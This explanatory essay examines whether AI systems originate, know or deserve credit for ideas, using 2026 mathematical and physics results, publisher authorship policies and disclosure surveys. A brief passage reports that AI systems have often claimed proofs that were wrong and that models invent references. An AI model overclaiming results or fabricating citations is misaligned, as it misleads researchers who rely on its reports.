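# Whether an AI's Ideas Are Its Own: Knowledge, Authorship and Credit for What Language Models Produce

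## What it means for an idea to be someone's own

Language models, the neural networks behind chat systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are trained to continue text. In 2026 they began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics with proofs that no person had worked out beforehand. People disagree about whether the ideas in such a proof are the system's own, partly because they mean different things by the question. Some are asking where the ideas came from, others who should be named as the paper's author, and others whether there is a thinker at all. Philosophers have long debated how knowing differs from guessing correctly, and publishers and courts have their own rules about who counts as an author or inventor.

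### The unit distance case

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates the problem with nine dots on paper. A row of dots an inch apart gives eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős found that a grid with a much finer, carefully chosen spacing does better, because many points that are not neighbours are then distance 1 apart. It gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count rises only a little faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

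OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The company said the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics, and that its staff had run it on a collection of Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

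The construction starts from Erdős's grid, which consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole. The new proof replaces them with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields, which form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. Such a lattice can contain many elements whose absolute value is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Shifting a lattice point by one of these elements gives a second point, and the two are exactly distance 1 apart when the lattice is projected onto the plane. Erdős enlarged the grid within one number system, while the model's proof keeps the size of the window fixed and increases the dimension. Each added dimension multiplies both the number of points and the number of pairs at distance 1, but it multiplies the pairs by more, which keeps the exponent above 1.

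According to Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Lijie Chen used the model that produced this proof, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified its answer. OpenAI then asked outside mathematicians to check it. Nine of them published a shorter version with their reflections in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They state that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition.

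Commentators disagree about how little people contributed before that point. A commenter on Gasarch's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), citing OpenAI's paper, said that an AI had written even the prompt, which asked for either a proof or a disproof. Another commenter was certain that staff had tuned the system over many failed attempts. The writer Gary Marcus called the proof AI-assisted. Gasarch, a computer scientist, suspected a continuum between "assisted" and "generated" but sided with "generated" because he trusted the nine mathematicians.

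The proof paper has a single author, "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, defended this in a comment under Gasarch's post. He wrote that building a model that can produce such a result takes the whole company, and that "singling out humans at the end of the funnel is simply inappropriate". In *Authorship in the AI Age*, Fortnow (2026) agreed with him about this paper and compared it with the one that verified the Higgs boson, which is signed "ATLAS Collaboration". But the Higgs paper lists nearly three thousand people at the end, and Fortnow thought OpenAI should do likewise if it published in a journal. In *Unit Distance from Your Own Work*, an anonymous blogger, "just a tourist", complained that researchers at such companies are hidden behind the brand. This is slightly overstated, since Sawin's paper names three of them.

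Mathematicians soon improved on the result under their own names. OpenAI's proof gave no value for δ. The simplified version by the nine mathematicians gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin, as sole author, raised it to 0.014.

Anthropic then published its own disproof, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, which uses a different method and proves less. It beats every bound of the form n^(1 + C/log log n), the sharper version of what Erdős conjectured, but its exponent still tends to 1, so it does not refute the looser version that OpenAI's proof refutes. A reader of Fortnow's blog remarked that "now we have 'Claude' as an author", and people have referred to the result by that name, although the paper's first page names no one between the title and the abstract.

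### Six questions in one

"Is it theirs?" can mean at least six things here:

- who originated the idea, in the sense of being the source from which it first came;
- who knows it to be true;
- whose thought it is, as opposed to one borrowed or repeated;
- who deserves credit, meaning praise for an achievement and not merely for having caused it;
- who must answer for it if it is wrong;
- who owns it in law.

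Among people the answers usually agree, which is why we use one word for all of them, but they can differ. A ghostwriter writes a politician's memoir and supplies much of its argument, while the politician signs it, receives the praise and faces the libel suit. Someone who correctly guesses the winner of a race came up with the prediction but did not know it was true. An engineer may invent a valve, understand it better than anyone else and receive a prize for it, while her employer owns the patent. And if a pupil works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, the thought is her own even though others had it more than two thousand years ago.

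A byline is poor evidence of authorship, which means being the person to whom a work is rightly attributed as its maker, even when every name on it is human. Gasarch's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026) describes two professors who prove a theorem, have a student write it up and leave their own names off to help her career. In another scenario, a mathematician whose conjecture started a project declines co-authorship because she does not really understand the finished paper. A reader added a real example from physics, in which George Gamow put his friend Hans Bethe on a paper with Ralph Alpher so that the names would echo alpha, beta, gamma. Alpher, who had done the work, resented this because readers assumed the more famous Bethe had done it.

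In the unit distance case, who originated the idea depends on which part of the proof one means. The towers of number fields go back to work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s, and mathematicians had already used them to build codes and sphere packings. Alon and colleagues trace other steps to Ellenberg and Venkatesh and to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. They identify the growing dimension as a novel ingredient, but one of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had thought of this too when he briefly looked for a counterexample. He found growing dimension "a very scary dynamic" and made no progress.

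Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, proposes measuring what remained to be found by the length of the shortest string of hints that would let experts reconstruct the proof, with extra weight for hints they would find surprising. "Look for a counterexample" would be a valuable hint, since Gowers had never thought to try it. Another, which Will Sawin suggested to him, is to use number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain primes small. Gowers suspects that the whole string is fairly short, and a later experiment fits this. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working on the same problem without internet access, arrived at the same central architecture for the proof. The researchers already knew that a counterexample existed, so the run is weaker evidence than a blind one would be. Still, it suggests that the published literature had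 brought the idea within reach of more than one system. That does not settle who originated it. Many human discoveries were within reach for decades before anyone made them, and Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, believes a team like theirs would have found this one if there had been any reason to assemble it.

The obvious worry about whether the model knew its result is that it was lucky. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof, told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something. A summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (2026), notes that with more computing time the model reached the proof in up to 48 per cent of repeated attempts. These remarks are compatible, because Litt was talking about the problem, which turned out to have a solution within reach, while the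 48 per cent measures how reliably the model solves that problem. Neither shows whether the model could tell its good attempts from its bad ones, which people did instead. Wood points out that AI systems have often claimed proofs that were wrong, and that the published success leaves those out. It is unclear whether anyone or anything knew that Erdős was mistaken after the model finished but before Sellke and Sawhney had checked its work.

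It is harder to establish whether a model borrowed a thought than whether a person did. Wood found closely related earlier ideas that the model's paper did not properly cite. She writes that if a human had left them out, colleagues would assume that the author had not known them and had come upon the ideas independently, because professional norms require citing what one has used. ChatGPT, however, is "in some sense 'familiar' with" all the previous work, so a missing citation does not support the same assumption. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of the text the model generated while solving the problem, does contain what looks like a moment of discovery. Pages of failed constructions are followed by the observation that the enormous degree of some algebraic examples might be a source of counterexamples, and then by the sentence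 "Number fields deserve a closer look." But outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's text, and a person or a model can work out a line of reasoning afresh from parts that came from elsewhere.

Credit depends on more than the quality of the result. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, without hesitation. Keith Devlin, writing for the Mathematical Association of America, observed that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, concluded that the AI had solved a problem for which Erdős once offered $500, but nobody has suggested paying the model. Fortnow imagines a researcher who writes a paper by email with a student, each contributing half, and then discovers that the student was mostly pasting in replies from ChatGPT. Fortnow thinks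 the student should come off the paper, yet it would feel strange for the researcher to sign it alone, so half the credit seems to belong to no one.

The remaining two questions, who is responsible for a work and who owns it, concern institutions more than minds. Most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because, they argue, a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. This paper has "OpenAI" on the byline, so a company at least takes responsibility for it. No one can own a mathematical truth, so the question of ownership hardly arises for the theorem itself, but it does arise for the text of a proof and for any invention a model devises.

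### What "the AI" refers to

To say that an idea belongs to "the AI" one has to say which thing that is, and there are several candidates.

Strictly speaking, a language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them. Given some text, the procedure computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Training adjusts the weights, first to make the model predict human writing well, and then to make it give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and a company can run copies of the model on many machines at once.

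Each running conversation or task is an instance. Thousands may run at a time, all with the same weights, and one instance has no access to what happens in another unless someone passes the text along. In the work behind Anthropic's disproof, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated instances of a model called Claude Mythos each developed approaches to the problem. One instance then summarised these approaches and passed them to further instances, which continued separately. For another result, on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic describes how 60 instances divided the work. Two developed the key mathematical ideas, and 13 fed ideas to those two. Thirty tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the initial paper. People who divided work this way would disagree about who should be listed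 as an author.

"Claude" is also the name of a persona, the stable character in which a language model speaks. A persona can outlast any one set of weights. The Decoder reports that Mythos found the unit distance proof and that a different model, Opus 4.7, prepared the published version. Both models are called Claude. A "Claude" byline could therefore refer to the weights that found the proof, to one of the instances running on them, or to the character the two models share.

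An agent is a language model given tools, memory and a task to pursue over many steps, so part of the work happens outside the model. The Gemini-based system in *Stellar Colosseum* went through 15 rounds of exploration, and ordinary software carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. An argument developed over those rounds depended on the stored notes as well as the model's weights, much as a person's long calculation depends on paper.

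None of these descriptions settles whether the system has an inner perspective. A thing has one if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's famous phrase, there is something it is like to be that thing, so that the world appears to it in some way. A person working on a proof usually has one, and the problem may look hopeless to them before they see a way in. A pocket calculator presumably has none. Whether any AI system has one is unsettled, and people tend to overlook this in everyday descriptions. Scientific American, explaining the model's persistence, wrote that it "experiences the costs and benefits of trial and error differently" from people. Read literally, that presupposes that the model has experiences. The first-person sentences in the model's chain of thought are no better as evidence, because a network trained on human writing would produce such sentences whether or not it had an inner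 perspective.

There are four competing views on who owns the ideas an AI system produces. The first is that they belong to the people who built, prompted and checked the system, and perhaps also to those whose writings it was trained on, with the model as their instrument. The second is that they belong to the AI system itself, because it did what we would call having an idea if a person had done it. The third is that they belong to no one, because an idea can have causes without having an author. The fourth is that they belong to the character the system plays, so the thinker behind a proof signed "Claude" would be Claude rather than the network that produces Claude's words.

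## The view that the ideas belong to people

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several scientific papers named it as a co-author. Most journals now forbid this, as Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) recount in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. The journals' main reason is that an author must be able to answer for the work. This is now the standard argument that only people can count as authors of what an AI system produces.

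### The accountability argument

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals. COPE (2023) gives two reasons not to list AI tools as authors. A tool cannot take responsibility for the submitted work, and because it is not a legal entity, it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The people who use the tool remain fully responsible for the manuscript, including the parts the tool wrote. The American Mathematical Society has adopted this statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

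The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors makes accountability part of its definition of an author. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
- draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content;
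- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for every aspect of it.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says chatbots do not qualify as authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. In a section added since, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the committee also tells authors not to cite an AI system as an author (ICMJE, 2026).

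The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, requires every author to be "an identifiable human being" who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the content (ACM, 2023).

Written out, the reasoning that COPE and the medical editors share is short:

1. The author of a work must be able to answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
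3. Therefore no AI system is an author.

The conclusion rules out the AI system as an author, but one could accept the whole argument and still hold that a proof generated by a model has no author. To conclude that people are the authors, the publishers also need a rule that somebody must answer for each paper and only people can. That rule is sensible for a journal, but people often answer for things they did not make, as an editor does for a newspaper. ACM does not need the argument because it requires authors to be human.

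It is also unclear what "cannot answer" means. A chatbot can answer questions about a proof and correct mistakes in it, sometimes better than the person who prompted it. COPE's examples are copyright and conflicts of interest, which concern legal standing. In a comment on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Authorship in the AI Age*, an ethics consultancy complained that the objection is called ethical but is actually legal. If it is only legal, a change in the law could remove it.

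Resnik and colleagues give an ethical version of this view and apply it to systems that work largely alone. They imagine a scientist who assigns a project to a "chief" AI agent and checks back two weeks later. By ordinary standards, the agent has done the research. It has directed other agents and laboratory robots, hired a few people for jobs the robots could not do, analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist likes the paper, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it.

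Resnik and colleagues reply that the agent has causal agency, the capacity to make things happen, but lacks moral agency, the capacity to act on moral choices. To be morally responsible for something, one must have caused it, be a moral agent, and have had a duty in the matter. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has caused the damage but is not to blame for it, while the parent who should have been watching may be. Resnik and colleagues hold that acting on a moral choice requires understanding one's duty and having an inner motivation to do it. They find too little evidence that current systems have what this understanding and motivation require, including a body, consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history and emotions such as guilt. They concede that some philosophers require less for moral agency, and they do not rule out that a future system might qualify.

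The plate example is not enough to support this view. The parent may have to pay for the plate, but nobody would say that the parent broke it. Similarly, the scientist may have to answer for the agent's paper without having done the work.

They call a version of this difficulty the "no eligible authors" problem. If the agent did nearly everything and the scientist only read the result, the agent is ineligible under their argument and the scientist has contributed too little to qualify. They would require people to contribute more from the start. Failing that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment afterwards, which they call less than ideal. This is reasonable advice for planning research, but we cannot use it to determine who authored a proof that already exists.

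Their treatment of misconduct shows that their position comes from wanting someone to be responsible for the work. They acknowledge that institutions do not usually hold a senior scientist fully responsible for the misdeeds of students, but they would hold the scientist responsible if an AI agent fabricated data. Otherwise, they say, no one would be responsible, which they find morally indefensible. That is a good reason to make people answer for AI-generated work, but it does not show that people had the ideas in it. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy rejects the argument's premise that scientific authorship requires this kind of responsibility.

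### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians addressed the question as a profession in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It appeared on 2 June, two weeks after OpenAI announced the unit distance proof, but a working group had been drafting it since a conference at Leiden University the previous September. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that the growing number of AI-written proofs was already a main concern at the conference. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 3,300 people had signed it by the end of July.

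The working group writes, under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", that credit and responsibility belong to humans and that mathematicians should not give them to automated systems. It adds that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". While the publishers argue that people must answer for the work, the working group argues that people did the work, even if it is hard to see which people.

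The group observes that models trained on published mathematics often return results without citing the work they combine. It therefore asks anyone who uses a model to search for the sources that made a result possible, and to say so in the paper if they cannot identify them. It holds the human authors alone responsible for the correctness of the proof and the completeness of the citations.

Two prominent mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales, have declined to sign partly because of the passage on authorship. Both consider an AI to be the legitimate author of the unit distance counterexample. Gowers imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves many of the open problems and translates its solutions into a form that a computer can check, which would leave a human with nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing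 of spheres, with extensive help from computers.

Their objections appear in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a post on Silicon Reckoner by Michael Harris of Columbia University, who belonged to the working group. Harris agrees with the passage but does not think it follows from the concept of an author. He calls Gowers's position "a perfectly valid answer" and says that pure reason will not settle the matter, because authorship is a fairly recent social convention. In his view, endorsing the Declaration is a political decision, in Aristotle's sense of politics as concerned with the common good.

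He supports this with the historian Peter Galison's examples from particle physics. In 1988, years before it had any measurements, a detector collaboration at Stanford decided that every physicist in the group would be an author of every physics paper and that the engineers should be included on the first one. In 1994 DØ, a detector collaboration at Fermilab, required its authors to spend twelve hours a week on activities related to the experiments, a number that doesn't follow from the meaning of the word "author".

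Harris thinks that authorship requires intending to be an author. In his example, if a heap of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he cites the gas leak at Bhopal in India. Courts spent decades deciding who was liable, and no one suggested that the leaking tank was at fault. But he considers his own analysis irrelevant, because he thinks mathematicians will decide the matter by political means.

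This position is easier to defend than the publishers' argument, because a counterexample cannot refute a choice. But Harris's defence supports only the rule about bylines and leaves open whose idea the proof was. The physicists were choosing among people who had all worked on the experiment, whereas a profession that reserves credit for humans might do so while agreeing that no human had the idea.

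OpenAI has exploited this gap. When it released ten further results that summer, it took responsibility for their correctness but declined to name human authors. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reproduces the company's statement that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would "misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of genuine human intellectual work". One of the Declaration's authors, writing privately to Harris, called this taking "all responsibility and no credit". Harris pointed out that the company would have to find human authors to publish in an ACM journal.

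### Which people?

If the ideas in an AI-generated proof belong to people, we should be able to say which people. In the unit distance case, the candidates are the researcher who gave the model the problem, the developers who built the model, OpenAI as an institution, and the mathematicians whose writings the model learned from.

#### The person who prompted

Lijie Chen used the model that produced the proof. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) makes the best argument for treating someone in that position as an author. It compares users of language models to senior authors in science.

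In their example, Professor Smith runs a research grant and asks her postdoc, Charlie, to draft a paper. She gives him the basic idea for the thesis, a rough structure for the argument and some representative citations. She criticises his draft, he revises it, and she checks the argument and the references before signing as senior author. Professor Jones does the same, except that her Charlie is a language model. She signs as sole author and states what the model did.

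Hurshman and colleagues then argue that Smith is an author, because she meets all four of the medical editors' conditions even though she has not written a word. Jones contributed the same things, so Jones is an author too. Requiring an author to write at least some of the text would block this argument, but it would also disqualify a great many scientists. A 2021 paper on Covid vaccines had more than 15,000 authors, and most of them cannot have written any of it. On this argument, opponents must either accept Jones as an author or change the rules in a way that would strip many existing authors of their status.

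They consider several differences between the two cases. A human postdoc learns from the collaboration and a model does not. They accept this as a possible reason to discourage what Jones does, but not as a reason to deny that she is an author. Models invent references, so Jones has to check more carefully than Smith. She may also have to vouch for every part of the paper, because the model cannot take responsibility for its part, and they suggest that this could make her more of an author than Smith.

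A deeper worry is that communication requires someone who means something by the words, and a model that predicts the next fragment of text may mean nothing. They answer that Jones supplies the meaning when she endorses the text as what she wants to say. This works well for an essay, whose author is largely the person who stands behind the claims, but less well for a discovery. If Jones endorses a proof, she asserts the theorem, but that does not make her the person who found the proof.

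The analogy also depends on what Jones contributes at the start, and nobody seems to have contributed much at that stage in the unit distance case. If the blog comment mentioned earlier is right, an AI wrote even the prompt. Another reader suggested that the author must then be whoever prompted the AI to write it. Chen's colleagues checked the answer, which resembles what Smith does at the end, but neither they nor Chen appear to have supplied the thesis or the structure of the argument.

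#### The developers

OpenAI holds that the credit belongs to everyone who built the model. A paper that four theoretical physicists published in February 2026 is a loose precedent. It listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as an additional author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe in *What does generative AI mean for science?*. The difficulty with crediting the developers is that they contributed in the same way to everything the model produces, including results in fields they have never heard of.

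Fortnow accepts the OpenAI byline for the unit distance paper, but in *Authorship in the AI Age* he argues that a model becomes a tool once a company releases it to the public. He says an outsider who uses it to answer an open question, "even with a single prompt", should disclose what the model did but does not need to add its makers as co-authors.

This matches how scientists treat other instruments, since astronomers do not list the people who built their computers. But the same weights could produce the same proof the day before release and the day after, and the developers would have done the same work. Fortnow's distinction therefore cannot depend on where the idea came from. It makes more sense as a rule about who chose to ask the question and will take responsibility for the answer. In the unit distance case, OpenAI did both and also built the model, so the distinction made no difference.

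Fortnow tests his view on a machine that reads papers and occasionally writes one without being prompted. He says the author is whoever built it. He leaves open who the author would be if someone merely told an ordinary agent to read papers, prove theorems and write up the results. If a released model is a tool, the obvious answer is the person who gave the instruction. That person could then become the author of any number of papers on subjects they had never thought about.

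#### The institution

A company is well placed to be accountable. It can hold copyright, declare its interests and pay damages, and it will probably still exist when someone finds a mistake. But the paper signed "OpenAI" does not fit the publishers' rules. ACM does not permit collective authorship. ICMJE allows a group name only if the corresponding author identifies the members who can take credit and responsibility, and it expects each of them to meet all four conditions. Fortnow recommends something similar. Naming individual employees again raises the question of what each of them contributed to the proof.

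#### The authors of the training data

The mathematicians whose work the model learned from have a better claim to the content. The proof relies on earlier constructions, and the work behind them is presumably part of what the Leiden Declaration calls "collective human labor". But these mathematicians did not choose the problem, see the paper or agree to answer for it, and many of them are dead. Fortnow would not list them as authors even if it were possible. He says mathematicians cite the people whose work they rely on and do not make them co-authors.

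Citation is the right comparison, though it assumes that somebody knows what the model relied on, and the unit distance paper did not properly cite some related work. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, thinks that worrying about this puts individual credit ahead of progress, and suggests instead that proven mathematics is a product of humanity as a whole. That would make the ideas in the proof human, but only in the sense that every theorem is human. Human mathematicians also learn nearly everything they use from other people, and we still say that some of them had ideas of their own, so the model's debt to earlier work does not by itself show that it had none.

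### The author who understands little

On any of these accounts, someone may sign a proof after typing one line and understanding little of the output. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, write that when AI is used, a correct result need not reflect what its named authors understood or contributed. They conclude that a published result is no longer enough to establish authorship or judge anyone's competence.

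William Kretschmer, a computer scientist in Texas, helped to select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), he reports that at least 12 of the 42 submissions he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. The people who submitted one paper confirmed in their reply to the referees that language models had written all of it and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past human reviewers, and intended to use the reviews to train their system.

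Defenders of human authorship mostly agree that people who simply accept a model's output are not its authors. Hurshman and colleagues exclude anyone who does not review the text critically. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without checking its output, and under US federal rules recklessness can be enough for a finding of misconduct. ACM's guidance required that a work not be primarily generated by an AI tool, according to a paraphrase by the cryptography conference Asiacrypt in its *Policy on use of AI tools by authors*.

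A journal can reject such papers. A harder case is a proof that is correct and important but that nobody understood when the model produced it. Mathematicians would hardly want to suppress it. The nine mathematicians who simplified the unit distance proof clearly count as authors of their explanation, but they do not claim the discovery.

Gowers would add that if a computer can verify the proof, there is less for a human to vouch for. This is true of the logic, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, which the Leiden working group singles out as difficult, and find the earlier work that the paper should cite. A person could take on both responsibilities for a proof that was entirely someone else's.

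### Disclosure in place of a byline

If only people can be listed as authors, the byline looks the same whether they worked on a problem for two years or a model solved it in an afternoon. The difference has to be recorded somewhere else, and mathematicians increasingly disclose it in a short statement about the use of AI.

For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, counted these statements by opening every new paper in two fields on the preprint server arXiv from 14 to 18 September 2026. The 152 papers had about 300 authors.

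| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |

Of the 67 papers that had a statement, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself. That is about a third of all the papers, and De Bie thinks the true share is probably higher. The 85 papers without a statement could have involved anything from no AI use to a complete proof by a model. His sample covers one week and two fields.

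De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or improve the one they had. He had received 33 replies when he published the results, some of them generated by AI. Several authors promised to add a statement, while others refused to say which model they had used. He recommends that authors state which models they used, for which sections, theorems or lemmas, and whether they used them to explore, prove or review. This would give readers much of the information they once inferred from the names on a paper. Most statements are not yet that useful. SODA required disclosure, but Kretschmer found that only a few authors gave enough detail to be of any value.

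Publishers are moving in different directions on disclosing AI use. Springer told the editors of a journal on whose board De Bie serves that by the end of the year it would require AI statements with all new submissions. ACM wanted full disclosure of any generated content in 2023 but has since relaxed its rule. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference on computing education, quotes the new version. Authors must still describe in detail how they used AI in the research, but they no longer have to disclose that it helped with the writing. The named authors are accountable for any problem in the paper, whatever its source.

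The change had happened by 9 June 2026, when a researcher who will co-chair another ACM conference welcomed it in *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026). The post ends by disclosing that an AI wrote most of it, that the whole job took about an hour, and that the researcher takes full responsibility for a text that reflects "100% my opinion". Hurshman and colleagues would probably count this as authorship, because the researcher supplied a comprehensive prompt and the source papers and went through several rounds of revision.

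## The view that the AI system is the author

Gowers and Hales, who declined to sign the Leiden Declaration, think the AI is the legitimate author of the unit distance counterexample. If they are right, a journal that accepts only human names puts the wrong names on some of its papers, however good its disclosure rules are. People who hold this view appeal to honesty towards readers and compare the AI to human colleagues who do the same work. Some philosophers add that AI systems really believe things and act on them.

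### Honesty about how a proof was made

OpenAI made the honesty argument in the summer of 2026, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of its model Astra had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. One result improves the upper limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Another shows that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. According to the company, the model found the arguments, and people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. The model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

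On the same page, OpenAI says it refuses to name human authors because "attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced". The implied reasoning is that readers assume the people named in a byline did the intellectual work, so a byline can mislead them even if everything below it is true, as when a student submits a thesis they bought.

This is a good argument against naming people who did not do the work, but it does not by itself justify naming Astra, because a paper with no names and a clear account of its origin would mislead nobody. The company says that its system generated the arguments but never calls the system an author.

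Harris, of the Leiden working group, ran OpenAI's statement through Pangram, a program designed to detect AI-written text. He reports on Silicon Reckoner that Pangram classified the sentence about honest attribution as AI-generated and the text around it as human. Harris has no opinion on how reliable Pangram is. If the classification was right, OpenAI published an AI-written sentence about honest attribution without saying who or what wrote it. Few readers would feel deceived, since a company is responsible for its statements whoever drafts them. But readers of a proof do want to know who found it.

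Opponents of AI authorship also want readers to know how AI was used. Resnik and colleagues will not call research agents "scientists", but they make accurate disclosure of what the agents did one of a scientist's three main responsibilities. Kretschmer opens his essay on the subject by disclosing that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, search for legal precedents, remind him of words he could define but not recall, and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol to the byline would have told readers less about what it did and implied that it contributed much more than it had.

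The share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

So honesty seems to require only disclosure. The best reply is that papers that cite the work repeat its byline but not its disclosure. A physics paper from February 2026 shows how this happens.

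### The gluon paper

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Each has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes its spin relative to its direction of motion. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate the probability that some particles will turn into others. They had often presumed that the amplitude is zero at the simplest level of calculation when exactly one gluon has minus helicity. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that the usual argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This can happen only if the momenta are complex numbers or if spacetime has two time dimensions.

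The paper gives explicit formulas for three to six gluons, and the six-gluon formula has 32 terms. In one special region, a much simpler formula covers any number of gluons. Once the standard factors are removed, its value is always 1, −1 or 0. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured this formula and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The authors then checked the solution by hand.

A student who had guessed or proved the key formula would normally be an author. The byline instead lists four physicists "and Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI". Weil therefore signed for the company, although Middleton and colleagues say he signed for ChatGPT 5.2. The people who hailed the paper as the first with an AI author were wrong.

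Credit for the result varies across the announcement and the papers. The headline of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), credits the model. The gluon paper's introduction says which model did what, but a later paragraph says that "we find" a pattern in the small cases, which "motivates a guess" at the general formula, and doesn't specify whose guess it was. A follow-up paper on gravity, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), lists the gluon paper under Guevara, Lupsasca, Skinner, Strominger and "K. Weil". A reader of that list would assume that five people had written the paper in the usual way.

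Guevara and colleagues clearly disclosed the models' part, but within weeks a citation left it out. That is a good reason to name the system as an author, although journals could fix the problem by changing how they print citations. A commenter on Silicon Reckoner suggests a compromise: an AI could be a co-author but never the sole author. ACM already makes every author responsible for the whole paper, so the human authors would answer for the AI's part. But the compromise assumes that an author can be responsible for nothing, which the publishers deny.

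### Parity with a human colleague

In Hurshman and colleagues' example, Professor Smith uses a postdoc and Professor Jones uses a language model in the same role. Earp (2025), in *Doing ethics with AI*, compares the model's role in such a case to that of a "junior author". He is asking whether the senior person still counts as an author, and he does not argue that the model does. But a postdoc who drafts the argument and revises it in response to criticism gets his name on the paper. Anyone who would name him but not the model has to point to a difference outside the draft, since the two drafts might be identical.

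Fortnow's story of the student who secretly forwards ChatGPT's replies illustrates the point better because the researcher, not knowing about the AI, judges each email on its merits and decides that the correspondent is doing half the work. When the researcher learns about the AI, the emails are as good as they were before, and the researcher has still done only half the work. Fortnow says in *Authorship in the AI Age* that it "would feel strange" for the researcher to sign alone. A supporter of AI authorship can explain this by saying that a co-author would be missing from the paper.

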